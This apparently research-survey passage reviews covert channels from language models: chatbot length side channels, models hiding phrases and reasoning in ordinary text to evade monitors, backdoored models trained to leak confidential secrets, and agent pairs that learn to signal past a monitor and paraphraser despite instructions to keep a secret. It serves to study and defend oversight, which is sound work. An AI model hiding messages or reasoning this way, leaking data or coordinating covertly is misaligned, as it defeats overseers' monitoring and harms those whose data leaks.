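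The chatbot built on GPT-4o leaked more than the API it used, because the API sends tokens in groups and the chatbot's own software split them up and passed them to the user one by one. A company that buys access to a well-protected model can undo the protection without noticing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues considered only one of the seven common set-ups in the survey fully defended: the chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. These sent tokens in groups and padded the packets to several thousand bytes.

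In four of six tests, adding up to 20 fake packets for every 100 real ones left the accuracy of topic identification almost unchanged. Adding as many fake packets as real ones reduced accuracy to between 12 and 39 percent.

### Making every answer look the same

The only complete remedy is to give every answer the same size and timing. Older research on web browsing indicates how much overhead this adds. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) reports that sending data at a constant rate more than doubles bandwidth, and that attackers broke defences with lower overhead by switching to a feature those defences did not hide. One compromise, which made pairs of web pages look alike, added about 31 percent to bandwidth and 34 percent to delay, according to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026).

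Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie calculated how much more time and data translation would take if every answer were made as slow and as large as the longest expected one. Tower would need an average of 93 percent more time and 67 percent more data. Two other translation models would need 108 percent more data but only about 13 percent more time, because their token counts varied less between languages.

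An operator can also pad each answer to the next power of two. With a maximum of 4,096 tokens, this leaves only 13 possible sizes, so the total length carries at most log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. No answer would double in size. Capping answers at 512 tokens without padding would leave 9 bits and rule out long answers. The server would also have to disguise the timing, or an observer could still estimate the real length from the delay.

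The user's software discards network padding before displaying the text, so anyone who receives the answer can still see its length. Padding therefore does not stop a model from signalling to its reader through length. Preventing that would require visible text of a fixed length, and asking the model for this is unreliable. When Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie changed the instruction "Provide an explanation" to request 60 words, the success rate of their attack on three especially vulnerable tasks fell from 88.2 to 61.9 percent for GPT-4o but rose from 79.3 to 80.3 percent for Gemma 2 9B.

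## What models have been shown to hide in ordinary text

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models managed to hide phrases of a few words in ordinary answers without outside software choosing their tokens. They were much worse at using hidden text to work something out. In ordinary prose, and without long training, they rarely got beyond the first few steps of a calculation.

### Three abilities

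Hidden messaging means placing a message that the model already knows in innocent text, such as a customer's PIN in gardening advice.

Encoded reasoning is reasoning in a code that readers can easily notice but can't understand. A reasoning trace full of invented words might hide a plan, but a monitor would detect that something was wrong.

Hidden reasoning means working through one problem in text that appears to be about something else. For example, a model could use what reads like advice about roses to plan how to get past a security check. The model has to record each hidden step in the text because the next step depends on it.

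Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, use these distinctions to ask how far a monitor can trust a reasoning trace. A complicated plan usually takes many written steps, so a trace without them is evidence that the model has not made the plan. This argument fails if a model can disguise the steps as something else. Hidden messaging doesn't undermine the argument, because a model can pass on a PIN it already knows without any reasoning steps. Schulz and colleagues say nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model, but developers take related abilities seriously. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping" among the relevant capabilities.

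### Passing on a short phrase

Zolkowski and colleagues found in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025) that leading models could hide messages in their answers. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Tailor, Pan and colleagues reused the phrases and prompt from that study in a new test with 7,200 answers. Three models answered ordinary requests while hiding a phrase of up to 20 characters, such as "ocean trash", using one of six rules. A second copy of the model was given the rule but not the phrase, and tried to recover it from the answer. If English is about half redundant, as Shannon estimated, 20 letters contain about 47 bits, as much information as three and a half four-digit PINs.

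Two of the rules spread the phrase over whole sentences. For a phrase of L letters, one needed at least L sentences and the other at least 2L − 1, so a 15-letter phrase took at least 15 sentences under the first rule and 29 under the second.

| Model | Phrases recovered, all six rules | Recovered, shorter sentence rule | Recovered, longer sentence rule | Answers too short for the longer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
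| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 99% | 95% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 79% | 72% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53% | 61% | 9% | 84% |

GPT-5.4 mini did badly on the longer rule mainly because it stopped writing too soon. A ten-sentence limit would have had a similar effect on every model, since it leaves room for only five letters under that rule. But the limit would not have stopped more compact rules. Under two of them, GPT-5.4 mini put the phrase into 652 of 800 answers as a literal string of encoded characters, which takes at most 40 characters for a 20-character phrase. The string is easy to spot in most of these answers, so the overall recovery rates include many messages that were not well hidden.

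Gemini 3.5 Flash often followed a rule in less obvious ways. It encoded the phrase "serene lakes" in 96 words, at one bit per word, but the prose was stilted. A monitor rated answers of this kind more suspicious than ordinary ones in 98 percent of comparisons, compared with 72 percent for a different pattern that also carried one bit per word.

Methods that hid less were harder to detect. A separate evaluation tested six models with eight rules. In eight of the 48 combinations, the monitor usually judged the ordinary answers more suspicious than those with a hidden message. All eight involved either the sentence rules or a rule that hid only four bits per answer. The messages may still be detectable, because the ordinary answers responded to different requests and another monitor might have judged the answers differently.

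Tailor and colleagues also varied the length of the hidden message. GPT-5.4 mini's messages got through in 84 percent of answers with two hidden bits and 76 percent with five. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the share fell from 23 to 4 percent. Guessing would give 25 and 3 percent, so this model transmitted almost nothing.

Recovery also depended on which model read the answers. Three models were given the rule and the same 158 answers, nearly all written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. A monitor built on one of the weaker readers could therefore miss a message even if its operator had discovered the rule.

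Using meaningful phrases probably made the task easier. When Tailor and colleagues changed a single letter of the hidden phrase, Gemini still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases. For example, it returned "media molds us" from a text that contained "meeia molds us". A decoder would not be able to correct errors in a random password by guessing the likely phrase.

### Reasoning in an open code

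Models often struggle with encoded reasoning, even though it doesn't have to pass for ordinary text. For *All Code, No Thought*, researchers trained and prompted up to ten models to reason through mathematics problems in each of 28 ciphers, and found that accuracy could drop significantly. Guo, who summarised the project, reports that reasoning in cipher beat answering directly only when the cipher was very simple. With ciphers of medium difficulty it didn't help, even though the models could translate them into English.

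*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that researchers trained to reason in a letter-substitution cipher. They asked it for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. Its encoded reasoning named the right person in 73.5 percent of cases and the right state in 83.7 percent. The researchers also tried prompting open models to reason in the cipher without this training, but none did so successfully.

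Schulz and colleagues found encoded reasoning much easier to teach, probably because their models needed only a few code words, one for each possible value in a short calculation. Their results do not show that models can easily learn to do mathematics in a full cipher.

### Reasoning under cover

To test hidden reasoning, Schulz and colleagues combined an ordinary request with a small calculation. In the simplest version, the model starts with the value 0 and follows a list of instructions to either keep or flip it. A harder version is a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. The model had to record the value after every move within an ordinary-looking answer and give the final value at the end. The researchers switched off its normal reasoning, so it could write things down only in the answer.

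Models can do some calculation internally before they write a token, so a correct final value doesn't prove that the model used its hidden record. Schulz and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model was right with no written working. They tried three ways to bring out the behaviour: prompting with worked examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good attempts), and supervised training on finished examples.

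Eight models were prompted to hide ten values in answers to real chatbot requests. When the prompt supplied the values, several models hid them accurately and still received low suspicion scores from the monitor. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 87 percent of the values right, with an average suspicion score of 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each value had five options, so the payload was about 23 bits, more than enough for a PIN.

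When the models had to calculate the values themselves, almost none were both accurate and inconspicuous. They typically got the first few values right and did no better than guessing on the rest. In the shell game, no model found the ball more often with hidden reasoning than without written working. GPT-5.5 improved when it could use an open code, but with hidden reasoning it did no better than without written working, however many examples it saw.

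Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, was trained by reinforcement learning with five keep-or-flip instructions hidden in answers to mathematics questions. It learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and hidden messaging within about a hundred steps, but its hidden reasoning was still only 69 percent accurate after 760 steps. Letting the model invent its own way of hiding the values did not help.

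Supervised training on enough finished examples did teach some models to hide reasoning in ordinary answers. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to get 95 percent of the hidden values right. The running sum is a calculation with nine inputs and three possible values.

| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
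| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning 30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 | 1,900 | not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 | – | – |

Hidden reasoning succeeded in six of eleven combinations and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures, Inkling and the Qwen shell game, are weak evidence because Schulz and colleagues stopped them after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed.

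Progress could also be sudden. Qwen first got a running sum right in all nine positions at step 4,300. Its rate of complete success was still below 10 percent at about step 9,500, but was above 90 percent about 900 steps later. An evaluator who tested only for complete success would have had little warning of the jump.

### When the cover task leaves choices open

The results changed when the ordinary request was a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to pack for the most value without exceeding a weight limit. Schulz and colleagues told the models to list several random attempts and pick the best. Because the contents of a random attempt are arbitrary, the models could record a hidden value in each one without making the answer worse.

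In 24 attempts at a task with 24 keep-or-flip instructions, GPT-5.5 recorded the correct value at every step. It gave the right final value in 92 percent of attempts, compared with 46 percent when it could not write any working and 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 needed only a prompt with eight examples. The other eight models in this test failed, and most of them were recording guesses within the first few steps.

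Reinforcement learning also taught Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to hide a nine-step calculation, within about twenty training steps, when every correct hidden value earned a reward. When only the final answer earned a reward, as is more likely in real training, this model stayed near chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100 percent by step 30. It had learned to keep the hidden record described in its prompt without being rewarded for the record itself. Its answers were more conspicuous, with an average suspicion score of 5.2, although the score was still falling when training stopped.

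Schulz and colleagues tested whether successful models used their records by changing one hidden value and letting the model continue. A model that relies on the record should carry the error forward. In the two knapsack models trained by reinforcement learning, 84 and 71 percent of later values reflected the error. In the Qwen model trained on running sums, errors in the first three values mostly did not affect later ones, but after an error beyond the fourth value, 80 to 95 percent of later values reflected it. The model could apparently recalculate three or four steps internally and needed the text for longer calculations. Some other models produced values that matched neither the true record nor the altered one, so the evidence that they used their records is less clear.

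Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because the model has to do too much at once. For each token that carries a hidden value, it must read the previous value, update it, hide the result and keep writing a sensible answer. A random attempt at a knapsack problem requires no thought about which items to choose, which leaves more capacity for the hidden calculation. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* offers a similar best guess, that writing under unusual constraints competes for computation with solving the problem. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet.

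### What a longer answer adds

A longer answer can carry a longer message, as the sentence rules show. For hidden reasoning, extra text helps only if the model can keep the calculation going. Suppose a model gets the first k of n keep-or-flip values right and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is

[k + (n − k)/2] / n = 1/2 + k/(2n)

With k = 2 and n = 5, this gives 70 percent, almost exactly where Qwen's reinforcement learning stalled. With k = 1 and n = 10, it gives 55 percent, and Qwen reached 54 to 59 percent on ten-step calculations using its own hiding method. As n grows, the answer has room for more hidden values, but the number of useful steps stays at k. GPT-5.5's knapsack answers differed because all 24 values were correct, so each extra attempt gave the model room for another step.

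*Early Signs* had reported a small exception in ordinary text. GPT-4.5's accuracy at tracking a changing state rose from 72.1 percent when it hid nothing to about 75.5 percent when the prompt asked it to hide its working in the answer. The gain appeared with short sequences and faded with longer ones. Zolkowski and colleagues took this as an early sign of hidden reasoning.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models of similar ability, and two of them improved. But the instructions for hiding the working also explained the task more fully, and adding that explanation alone raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models. A larger follow-up that corrected for this still found gains of 3.7 and 5.3 points in the two models. A hidden record can't explain these gains, because the values read from the answers were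 right no more often than chance.

The follow-up also tested whether the models benefited just from having more room to write. When Qwen3-235B had to track twelve changes, its accuracy was 49.9 percent at baseline, 48.6 percent when it wrote a full, ordinary answer before giving the final state, and 58.3 percent when it was instructed to hide its working. Longer answers were slightly less accurate in every condition. Schulz and colleagues think the instruction may have made the model go through the task one move at a time, but they have not tested this.

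These findings are a reason to trust long traces of ordinary prose somewhat more than the success of hidden messaging would suggest, but they may not hold for stronger models. Schulz and colleagues tested leading models only with prompts and used reinforcement learning only on small and mid-sized ones, and the models that succeeded in the knapsack tests were the more capable ones. The work of AI agents also involves many choices that hardly matter, such as variable names in code, so it may be easier to hide messages in than an essay of the same length.

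### A model altered to leak

Hidden messaging becomes more reliable when somebody trains a model for it. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who alters an open model so that its answers contain hidden secrets from its context. The attacker publishes the model as a tool for tasks such as replying to emails. A company installs it on its own computers and gives it confidential documents. The attacker doesn't need access to those computers, because the secrets leave in the company's emails and reports.

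Meier and colleagues trained several models to hide 32-bit secrets in ordinary text. The table shows how often the models recovered a secret with every bit correct. The secrets in all three columns were new to the models.

| Model | Prompts seen in training | New prompts | Prompts seen in training, three answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.4% | 56.1% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 78.0% | 59.7% | 97% |

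The paper's figures of 87 percent for one answer and over 97 percent for three thus come from different models. Both depend on the attacker knowing roughly what the company will ask. Recovery was also less accurate when the secret was in the middle of a longer text, where Llama 3 8B got 79 percent of the bits right instead of 99 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent right.

Each secret was four lower-case letters, which a computer normally stores as 32 bits. There are only 456,976 such combinations, so the secret contained 18.8 bits of information, still more than a four-digit PIN. The first 32 tokens of the answer carried the whole secret, so a limit of 32 tokens, or about 24 words, would not have stopped it from leaking.

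Longer secrets need more text and models trained on secrets of similar length. Models trained only on 32-bit secrets became much less accurate at 40 bits and above. When Meier and colleagues included secrets of up to 64 bits in the training, Llama 3 8B got about 99 percent of the bits right at 64 bits. Its accuracy fell again for secrets longer than any it had trained on.

The alteration left visible traces. Human readers who knew that some answers might be compromised identified just over 60 percent of the compromised answers from the two models in the table and mislabelled 3 percent of the normal ones. Odd spellings and capital letters were common clues. Readers who saw a normal and a compromised answer side by side told them apart about nine times in ten. The altered models also did worse on several standard tests, especially at following precise instructions, where Llama 3 8B's score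 fell by 19 percentage points and Ministral's by 56. An ordinary user might still blame such flaws on a mediocre model.

A company can remove the hidden behaviour without knowing it exists, by training the model further on harmless examples. After about 1,500 examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96 to 65 percent, and Meier and colleagues could no longer recover any secret in full. After 7,000 examples, the bits were no more accurate than random guesses.

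Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, got much lower recovery rates with the original hiding scheme. Their version of Llama 8B transmitted 17 percent of secrets without error on similar prompts, compared with 90 percent for a model that Meier and colleagues had trained by the same method. The attack therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of training. Westphal and colleagues also showed that an outsider could learn to decode the original scheme perfectly. They designed a scheme that was harder to decode without a key, which raised the recovery rate for Llama 8B to 30 percent. A similar scheme raised the rate for a model with 70 billion parameters from 9 to 19 percent.

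To detect such an alteration, Westphal and colleagues examined the numbers a model computes internally before it chooses a token. Simple classifiers could recover the secret from these numbers with up to 33 percent higher accuracy in altered models than in unaltered ones, even when the secret could not be decoded from the answers themselves. Comparing a model's answers with those of the original is a poor way to find the alteration, because harmless training also changes how a model writes.

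## What paraphrasing removes and what gets through

An operator who can't access a model's internals can't retrain it to remove a hidden behaviour or inspect it for one, but can have a second model paraphrase every answer. In Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 tests of this defence, almost every hiding scheme got fewer than two bits per answer past the paraphraser. Experiments in 2026 found signals that survive much better, either because they are part of the text's meaning or because the sender and receiver have learned to work around the paraphraser.

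### Rewriting with a weaker model

A strong model writes the answer, and the paraphraser rewrites it before it leaves the system. To test the defence, researchers give a decoder the hiding scheme and check whether it can recover the payload from the rewritten text. They also compare the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing, because a paraphraser could remove every payload by deleting the whole answer.

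The defence fails if the paraphraser detects the hidden message and reproduces it. Roger and Greenblatt therefore propose using a paraphraser too weak to decode the message. They mostly used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite answers from the stronger GPT-4. Rewriting a good answer is often easier than producing one, so a weaker model doesn't have to lower the quality much. At OpenAI's prices in October 2023, paraphrasing added about 5 percent to the cost of a GPT-4 answer. It added about 50 percent to the waiting time.

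The paraphraser was tested with two sets of instructions. One told it to keep all the information in the answer. The other included the user's question and told it to keep only what was relevant to that question, so that it could drop odd details that might carry a payload.

Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs to hide information instead of waiting for models to learn to do it. This probably makes the test harder for the defender, since a program can use secrets agreed in advance and calculations that a model could not do while writing. But they also favoured the defender by excluding schemes that exploit weaknesses of a particular paraphraser. They reasoned that an operator would train the paraphraser after the strong model was finished and could correct such weaknesses.

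### Estimating the residual capacity

The residual capacity is the number of bits that can still get through after a defence. Roger and Greenblatt estimated it from two numbers: the payload size in bits, n, and the share of payloads that the decoder recovered exactly, f. They assumed that a payload either arrives intact or turns into one of the other 2ⁿ − 1 possible payloads at random. The capacity is then

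C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

Suppose a scheme hides 30 bits per answer and the decoder recovers 5 percent of the payloads after rewriting. The second term is 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.22 and the third is 0.95 × 30.07 = 28.57, so C is about 1.2 bits per answer. For large payloads, C is close to f × n, which is 1.5 bits here. C is lower because the receiver can't tell which payloads arrived intact. If the decoder only guesses, f is 1/2ⁿ and the formula correctly gives zero.

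The estimate can be too low because it gives no credit for a nearly correct payload. If rewriting always flipped exactly one of the 30 bits, at a random position, f and C would both be zero. Yet a suitable code could still send about 25 bits, since the only uncertainty is which bit flipped. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge this weakness. They tried two other estimates, including one that gives credit for payloads with only a few wrong bits, and found that the choice made little difference to their results.

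### What the 2023 tests found

The tests used 256 varied instructions, many of them open-ended, and 254 mathematics questions. Two of the six hiding schemes were adapted from watermarking, which slightly changes the probabilities of words so that software can recognise the text later. The other four used prompts instructing a model to hide a payload of 4 to 30 bits in the content or opening of its answer, or to devise its own way of hiding it.

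Some schemes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After rewriting, almost all of them carried fewer than two bits, and only the schemes that damaged the answers most still carried more than one. The answers averaged about 750 to 1,300 bytes, so two bits per answer is at most about three bits per kilobyte, compared with about 600 bits of entropy per kilobyte in an ordinary answer.

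Rewriting barely affected the quality of the mathematics answers. GPT-4's answers kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. On the varied instructions, rewriting reduced quality by 8 percent, measured by how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the answer to a reference answer. Roger and Greenblatt expect larger losses where the exact wording matters, as in poetry.

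Some payloads survived paraphrasing intact. In one example, a user asked for a password and the model suggested one that contained the 30-bit payload. The paraphraser copied it, because changing a password makes it useless. In another, the payload was the name of an invented town in a story, and the paraphraser kept the name.

Roger and Greenblatt explain with a short calculation why such cases are hard to eliminate. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each recognise a hidden payload of n bits with probability q, independently of each other. The payload gets through if the decoder recognises it and the paraphraser does not, so the average is about

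n × q × (1 − q)

bits per answer. For 30 bits and q = 0.5, this is 7.5 bits. Even if both recognise nine payloads in ten, 2.7 bits get through. A second model that rates how suspicious each answer looks can catch the most obvious cases. But when a scheme checked its own answers for suspicious features and replaced those that would fail, it still got an average of two bits through, with only a small loss of quality.

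### Why length still matters

At three bits per kilobyte, the total amount of hidden information still grows with the length of the text. A kilobyte of English is about 250 tokens, so 1,000 tokens could carry 12 bits and 10,000 could carry 120. A four-digit PIN, which is 13.3 bits, would need about 1,100 tokens. Paraphrasing makes the hidden channel much slower, but an operator who wants to limit the total also has to limit the amount of text.

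Limiting the length of each answer may not be enough, because several of the schemes hid a fixed number of bits in each one, whatever its length. At two bits per answer, a four-digit PIN takes at least seven answers to send.

The low rate is more reassuring for hidden reasoning, where each step depends on the one before it. Roger and Greenblatt suggest rewriting a long reasoning trace section by section, so that only a few hidden bits pass from one section to the next. In the shell game with five cups, recording the ball's position takes log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. At three bits per kilobyte, the model could record one hidden step about every 190 tokens, and it would need extra text to protect the record against errors.

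They also showed that a short hidden record can be enough to change a model's behaviour. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to agree with users' political views, which it had to infer from a clue about a past presidential election. Without written reasoning, it matched the user's view 54 percent of the time. When it learned to use the wording of its opening sentence to record which of 18 elections the clue referred to, it succeeded about 80 percent of the time, although it didn't learn the code properly in two of the six training runs. The record contained at most log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits. A paraphraser that let through fewer than two bits would usually have destroyed it.

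### What even a perfect paraphraser leaves

The 2023 figure describes six particular schemes and says little about the best possible one. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, give a more general reason why paraphrasing is insufficient: it leaves the entropy of the meaning. Suppose a text A has the meaning M. Its entropy has two parts:

H(A) = H(M) + H(A | M)

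The second part is the freedom to express the same meaning in different words. An ideal paraphraser replaces it with random choices of its own, so the rewritten text A′ depends on the original only through M. The information that A′ can carry about a payload S therefore has the limit

I(S; A′) ≤ I(S; M) ≤ H(M)

How much hidden information gets through a perfect paraphraser depends heavily on what the user asked. If a user asks for an example of a mammal and the model could equally well name any of 64, its choice can carry six bits. No faithful paraphraser can remove them, because replacing "otter" with "badger" changes the answer. The final answer to an arithmetic problem can carry almost nothing this way, because the model has almost no choice about what to say.

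Real paraphrasers also leave in place choices they can't safely change. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number for use in encryption. The paraphraser may suspect that the number hides something but be unable to produce a replacement. A random prime of 1,024 bits takes more than 1,000 bits to specify, far more than the wording of a typical answer does.

Program code poses a different problem because the paraphraser may not understand it well enough to know which changes are harmless. If a program makes ten function calls whose order doesn't matter, there are 3.6 million possible orders, so the choice of order can carry 21.8 bits. A paraphraser too weak to tell whether the order matters has to leave it alone or risk breaking the program.

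An operator can reduce these choices by penalising unusual ones. Roger and Greenblatt suggest favouring standard textbook examples, primes from common cryptographic libraries and strict code formatting rules, all of which lower the entropy of the answer before it is paraphrased. Roger and Greenblatt also warn that the defence could become impractical if the strongest models become far more capable than the strongest model operators can trust to paraphrase.

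### Formatting, wording and meaning in 2026

Anwar and colleagues tested how well rewriting removes signals hidden in formatting, wording and meaning. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to summarise loan applications and hide one bit, the applicant's nationality, in each summary. A separate run of the same model read the summary and predicted whether the bank had approved the loan. In the invented data, approval depended entirely on nationality. Predictions based on the financial facts alone could have reached only about 70 percent accuracy.

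They tried two schemes of each kind, with 1,000 summaries per scheme. They told a mild paraphraser to keep every detail and an aggressive one to disrupt anything that might carry a hidden signal. The table gives the accuracy of the model's predictions.

| Where the signal was | No rewriting | Mild rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording and grammar | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
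| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the six signals, although all were simple. Aggressive rewriting worked much better against signals in formatting and wording. If the errors fall evenly on both nationalities, 61 percent accuracy means about 0.04 bits got through. At least 0.7 bits remained for the two signals carried by meaning.

Aggressive rewriting also damaged the summaries. A model that compared the rewrites with the originals judged that 16 percent of the aggressive rewrites had lost or changed important content, compared with 3 percent of the mild ones. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". Vague wording removed some of the reasons for rejecting an application. When Anwar and colleagues tested summaries without hidden signals, aggressive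 rewriting lowered accuracy from 67 to 59 percent on loans that the bank had rejected.

Neither paraphraser changed the length much. Depending on the scheme, mild rewrites averaged 0.97 to 1.14 times the length of the originals, and aggressive ones 0.90 to 1.32 times. A crude length signal, such as a short answer for yes and a long one for no, would therefore probably survive both.

Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals carried by the pattern of a model's reasoning rather than its wording often survived ordinary rewriting. But a rewriter that was told what to look for reduced the share of messages recovered in full by 58 to 72 percentage points.

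Light editing may not remove even signals carried by the wording. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports a test of models altered to leak secrets, like those in the previous section. Because the models repeated the secret throughout the text, a decoder that skipped the part carrying the first 64 bits still read 95.8 percent of the bits correctly from Llama 8B's output. The test did not include paraphrasing, but it suggests that a rewriter has to change the whole text thoroughly.

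The weaknesses of paraphrasing also affect a test that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, the test starts with reasoning traces that led to correct answers. One copy of an earlier version of the model learns from the original traces and another from paraphrased ones. If both copies perform equally well, that suggests the model did not depend on anything hidden in the wording, but the same result would occur if a hidden signal had survived the paraphrasing. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning.

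Anwar and colleagues planted their signals, and signals that a model developed by itself might be less regular and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room for emphasis and interpretation than mathematical reasoning does.

### Senders that adapt to the rewriter

In the experiments described so far, the sender had no chance to learn from the paraphraser. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of AI agents that chance. In each round of a simulated security incident, one agent knew which of four network connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this secret. It wrote an update based on a public report, and the other agent used the update to choose which connection to block. Both then learned whether the choice was right. A monitor checked every update.

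After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Dineen and colleagues then had another copy of the same model rewrite the final updates, and success fell to 45 percent. Some of this drop could have come from changes to the facts. The researchers judged that the public report supported the original update and the rewrite kept its facts in only 28 of 160 cases. In those 28 cases, correct choices fell from 28 to 12, so faithful rewriting also disrupted the signal.

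When the rewriter was present from the first round, however, the pair learned to communicate in all three games, even though the sender saw only its own wording and the receiver saw only the rewritten version. They finished with success rates of 75, 87.5 and 87.5 percent, compared with 100 percent in matching games without rewriting.

A choice among four options carries two bits, so n = 2 in Roger and Greenblatt's formula. The formula gives a capacity of 1.9 bits per update before rewriting, 0.14 bits when the rewriter appeared only at the end, and 0.8 to 1.3 bits for the pairs that had learned with the rewriter in place. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but a test that adds paraphrasing only after a code has formed could clearly make the defence look several times stronger than it would be in regular use.

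The paraphraser can also add signals. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase texts on other subjects. They then trained a second model on the paraphrases, and its preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. The effect appeared even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. This result concerns models trained on paraphrased text, not people who read it, but it is a reason to choose the paraphrasing model carefully.

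### Comparing what a receiver and a monitor can use

Measuring residual capacity requires knowing the payload, which is possible in an experiment but rarely in practice. The comparison that Anwar and colleagues proposed in February 2026, between a receiver that may know the code and an equally able monitor that does not, works without it. They measure how much the same text helps each of the two with a chosen task. If accuracy is the measure of success, a model's gain is

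gain = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the monitor's. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

normalised gap = 1 − (monitor's gain / receiver's gain)

A value of 0 means that the text helps both equally, and a value of 1 means that it helps only the receiver.

Anwar and colleagues used the measure to train a paraphraser. A small model had learned to track a series of coin flips in its reasoning trace, using code words for heads and tails. As the receiver, it had to give the final state of the coin. The researchers rewarded one paraphraser for reducing the gap and penalised it if the receiver's answers became less accurate. They trained a second paraphraser the same way, but without the reward for reducing the gap.

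| Paraphraser | Receiver's gain | Monitor's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 points | 3.5 points | 0.93 |
| Trained only to preserve the receiver's answer | 51.2 points | 4.5 points | 0.91 |
| Trained to close the gap | 51.1 points | 48.0 points | 0.06 |

The successful paraphraser translated the hidden content into text the monitor could read, and the receiver lost almost nothing. This is useful to an operator who wants to follow a model's reasoning, but the information would still leak to an outsider unless the operator blocked the text after reading it. The paraphraser was also trained on this particular code, so its success doesn't show that it could translate an unfamiliar one.

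The gap also narrowed when the monitor reasoned for longer. Anwar and colleagues made two monitors, with 3 and 14 billion parameters, reason about the traces up to a set number of tokens. As this number rose, the monitors worked out the meaning of the code words more often. The code had only two words, and the researchers prompted the monitors to decode any code words they found, so a subtler code might be harder to decode. Still, the result suggests that a limit on output length should not apply to the monitor's own reasoning.

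The size of the gap depends on the task. In one test, Anwar and colleagues put the words of reasoning traces into a simple cipher but left the numbers readable. On school mathematics questions, the monitor's disadvantage was less than one percentage point in giving the answer, but 45 points in noticing whether the trace contained a remark about being tested. An operator who used only the first task would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

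The normalised gap also depends on the choice of monitor. In one comparison, where a version of GPT-4.1 had learned to write its reasoning in cipher, the gap was 0.20 with the ordinary GPT-4.1 as monitor and 1.00 with GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty response to the encoded text, so the larger gap may reflect GPT-5 not attempting to decode the text. A monitor that is less capable than the receiver can also produce a gap when nothing is hidden.

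The gap measures how useful the hidden information is, while capacity measures how much of it there is. In the coin task, one bit was enough for a gap of nearly 1 because it decided the answer. A thousand hidden bits irrelevant to the task would produce no gap. A signal that everyone can read would also produce no gap. In another test, the tone of a model's loan summaries revealed the right decision, but an untrained monitor predicted the decision as accurately as the receiver, with both right about 88 percent of the time.

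To use the measure, an operator must be able to replay the text to both models and observe its effect soon afterwards, so the measure could miss a message that the receiver acts on only weeks later. A receiver that knew about the test could also hide the gap by deliberately performing badly.

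## How few bits agents need to coordinate

Two agents that already understand the same K plans need only log₂ K bits to choose one, if all the plans are equally likely. Choosing between two plans takes one bit, and choosing among about a thousand takes ten. The length of the plans doesn't matter, whereas someone stealing a document through a hidden channel has to send the whole text. In 1775, lanterns in a Boston church tower showed which way British troops were leaving the city, one for the land route and two for the water. This one-bit signal was enough because the people watching for it already knew what to do in either case.

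In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing cut most hiding schemes to fewer than two bits per answer. That would make stealing a document much harder, but it wouldn't necessarily stop agents from coordinating on one of two plans.

### The strategic confinement argument

Lampson advised reducing the capacity of a leak that nobody could close. Schroeder de Witt argued in June 2026 that this can fail when there are reasoning agents at both ends of the channel. The argument uses Lampson's setting, in which a service can leak a customer's data to the service's owner through the bill.

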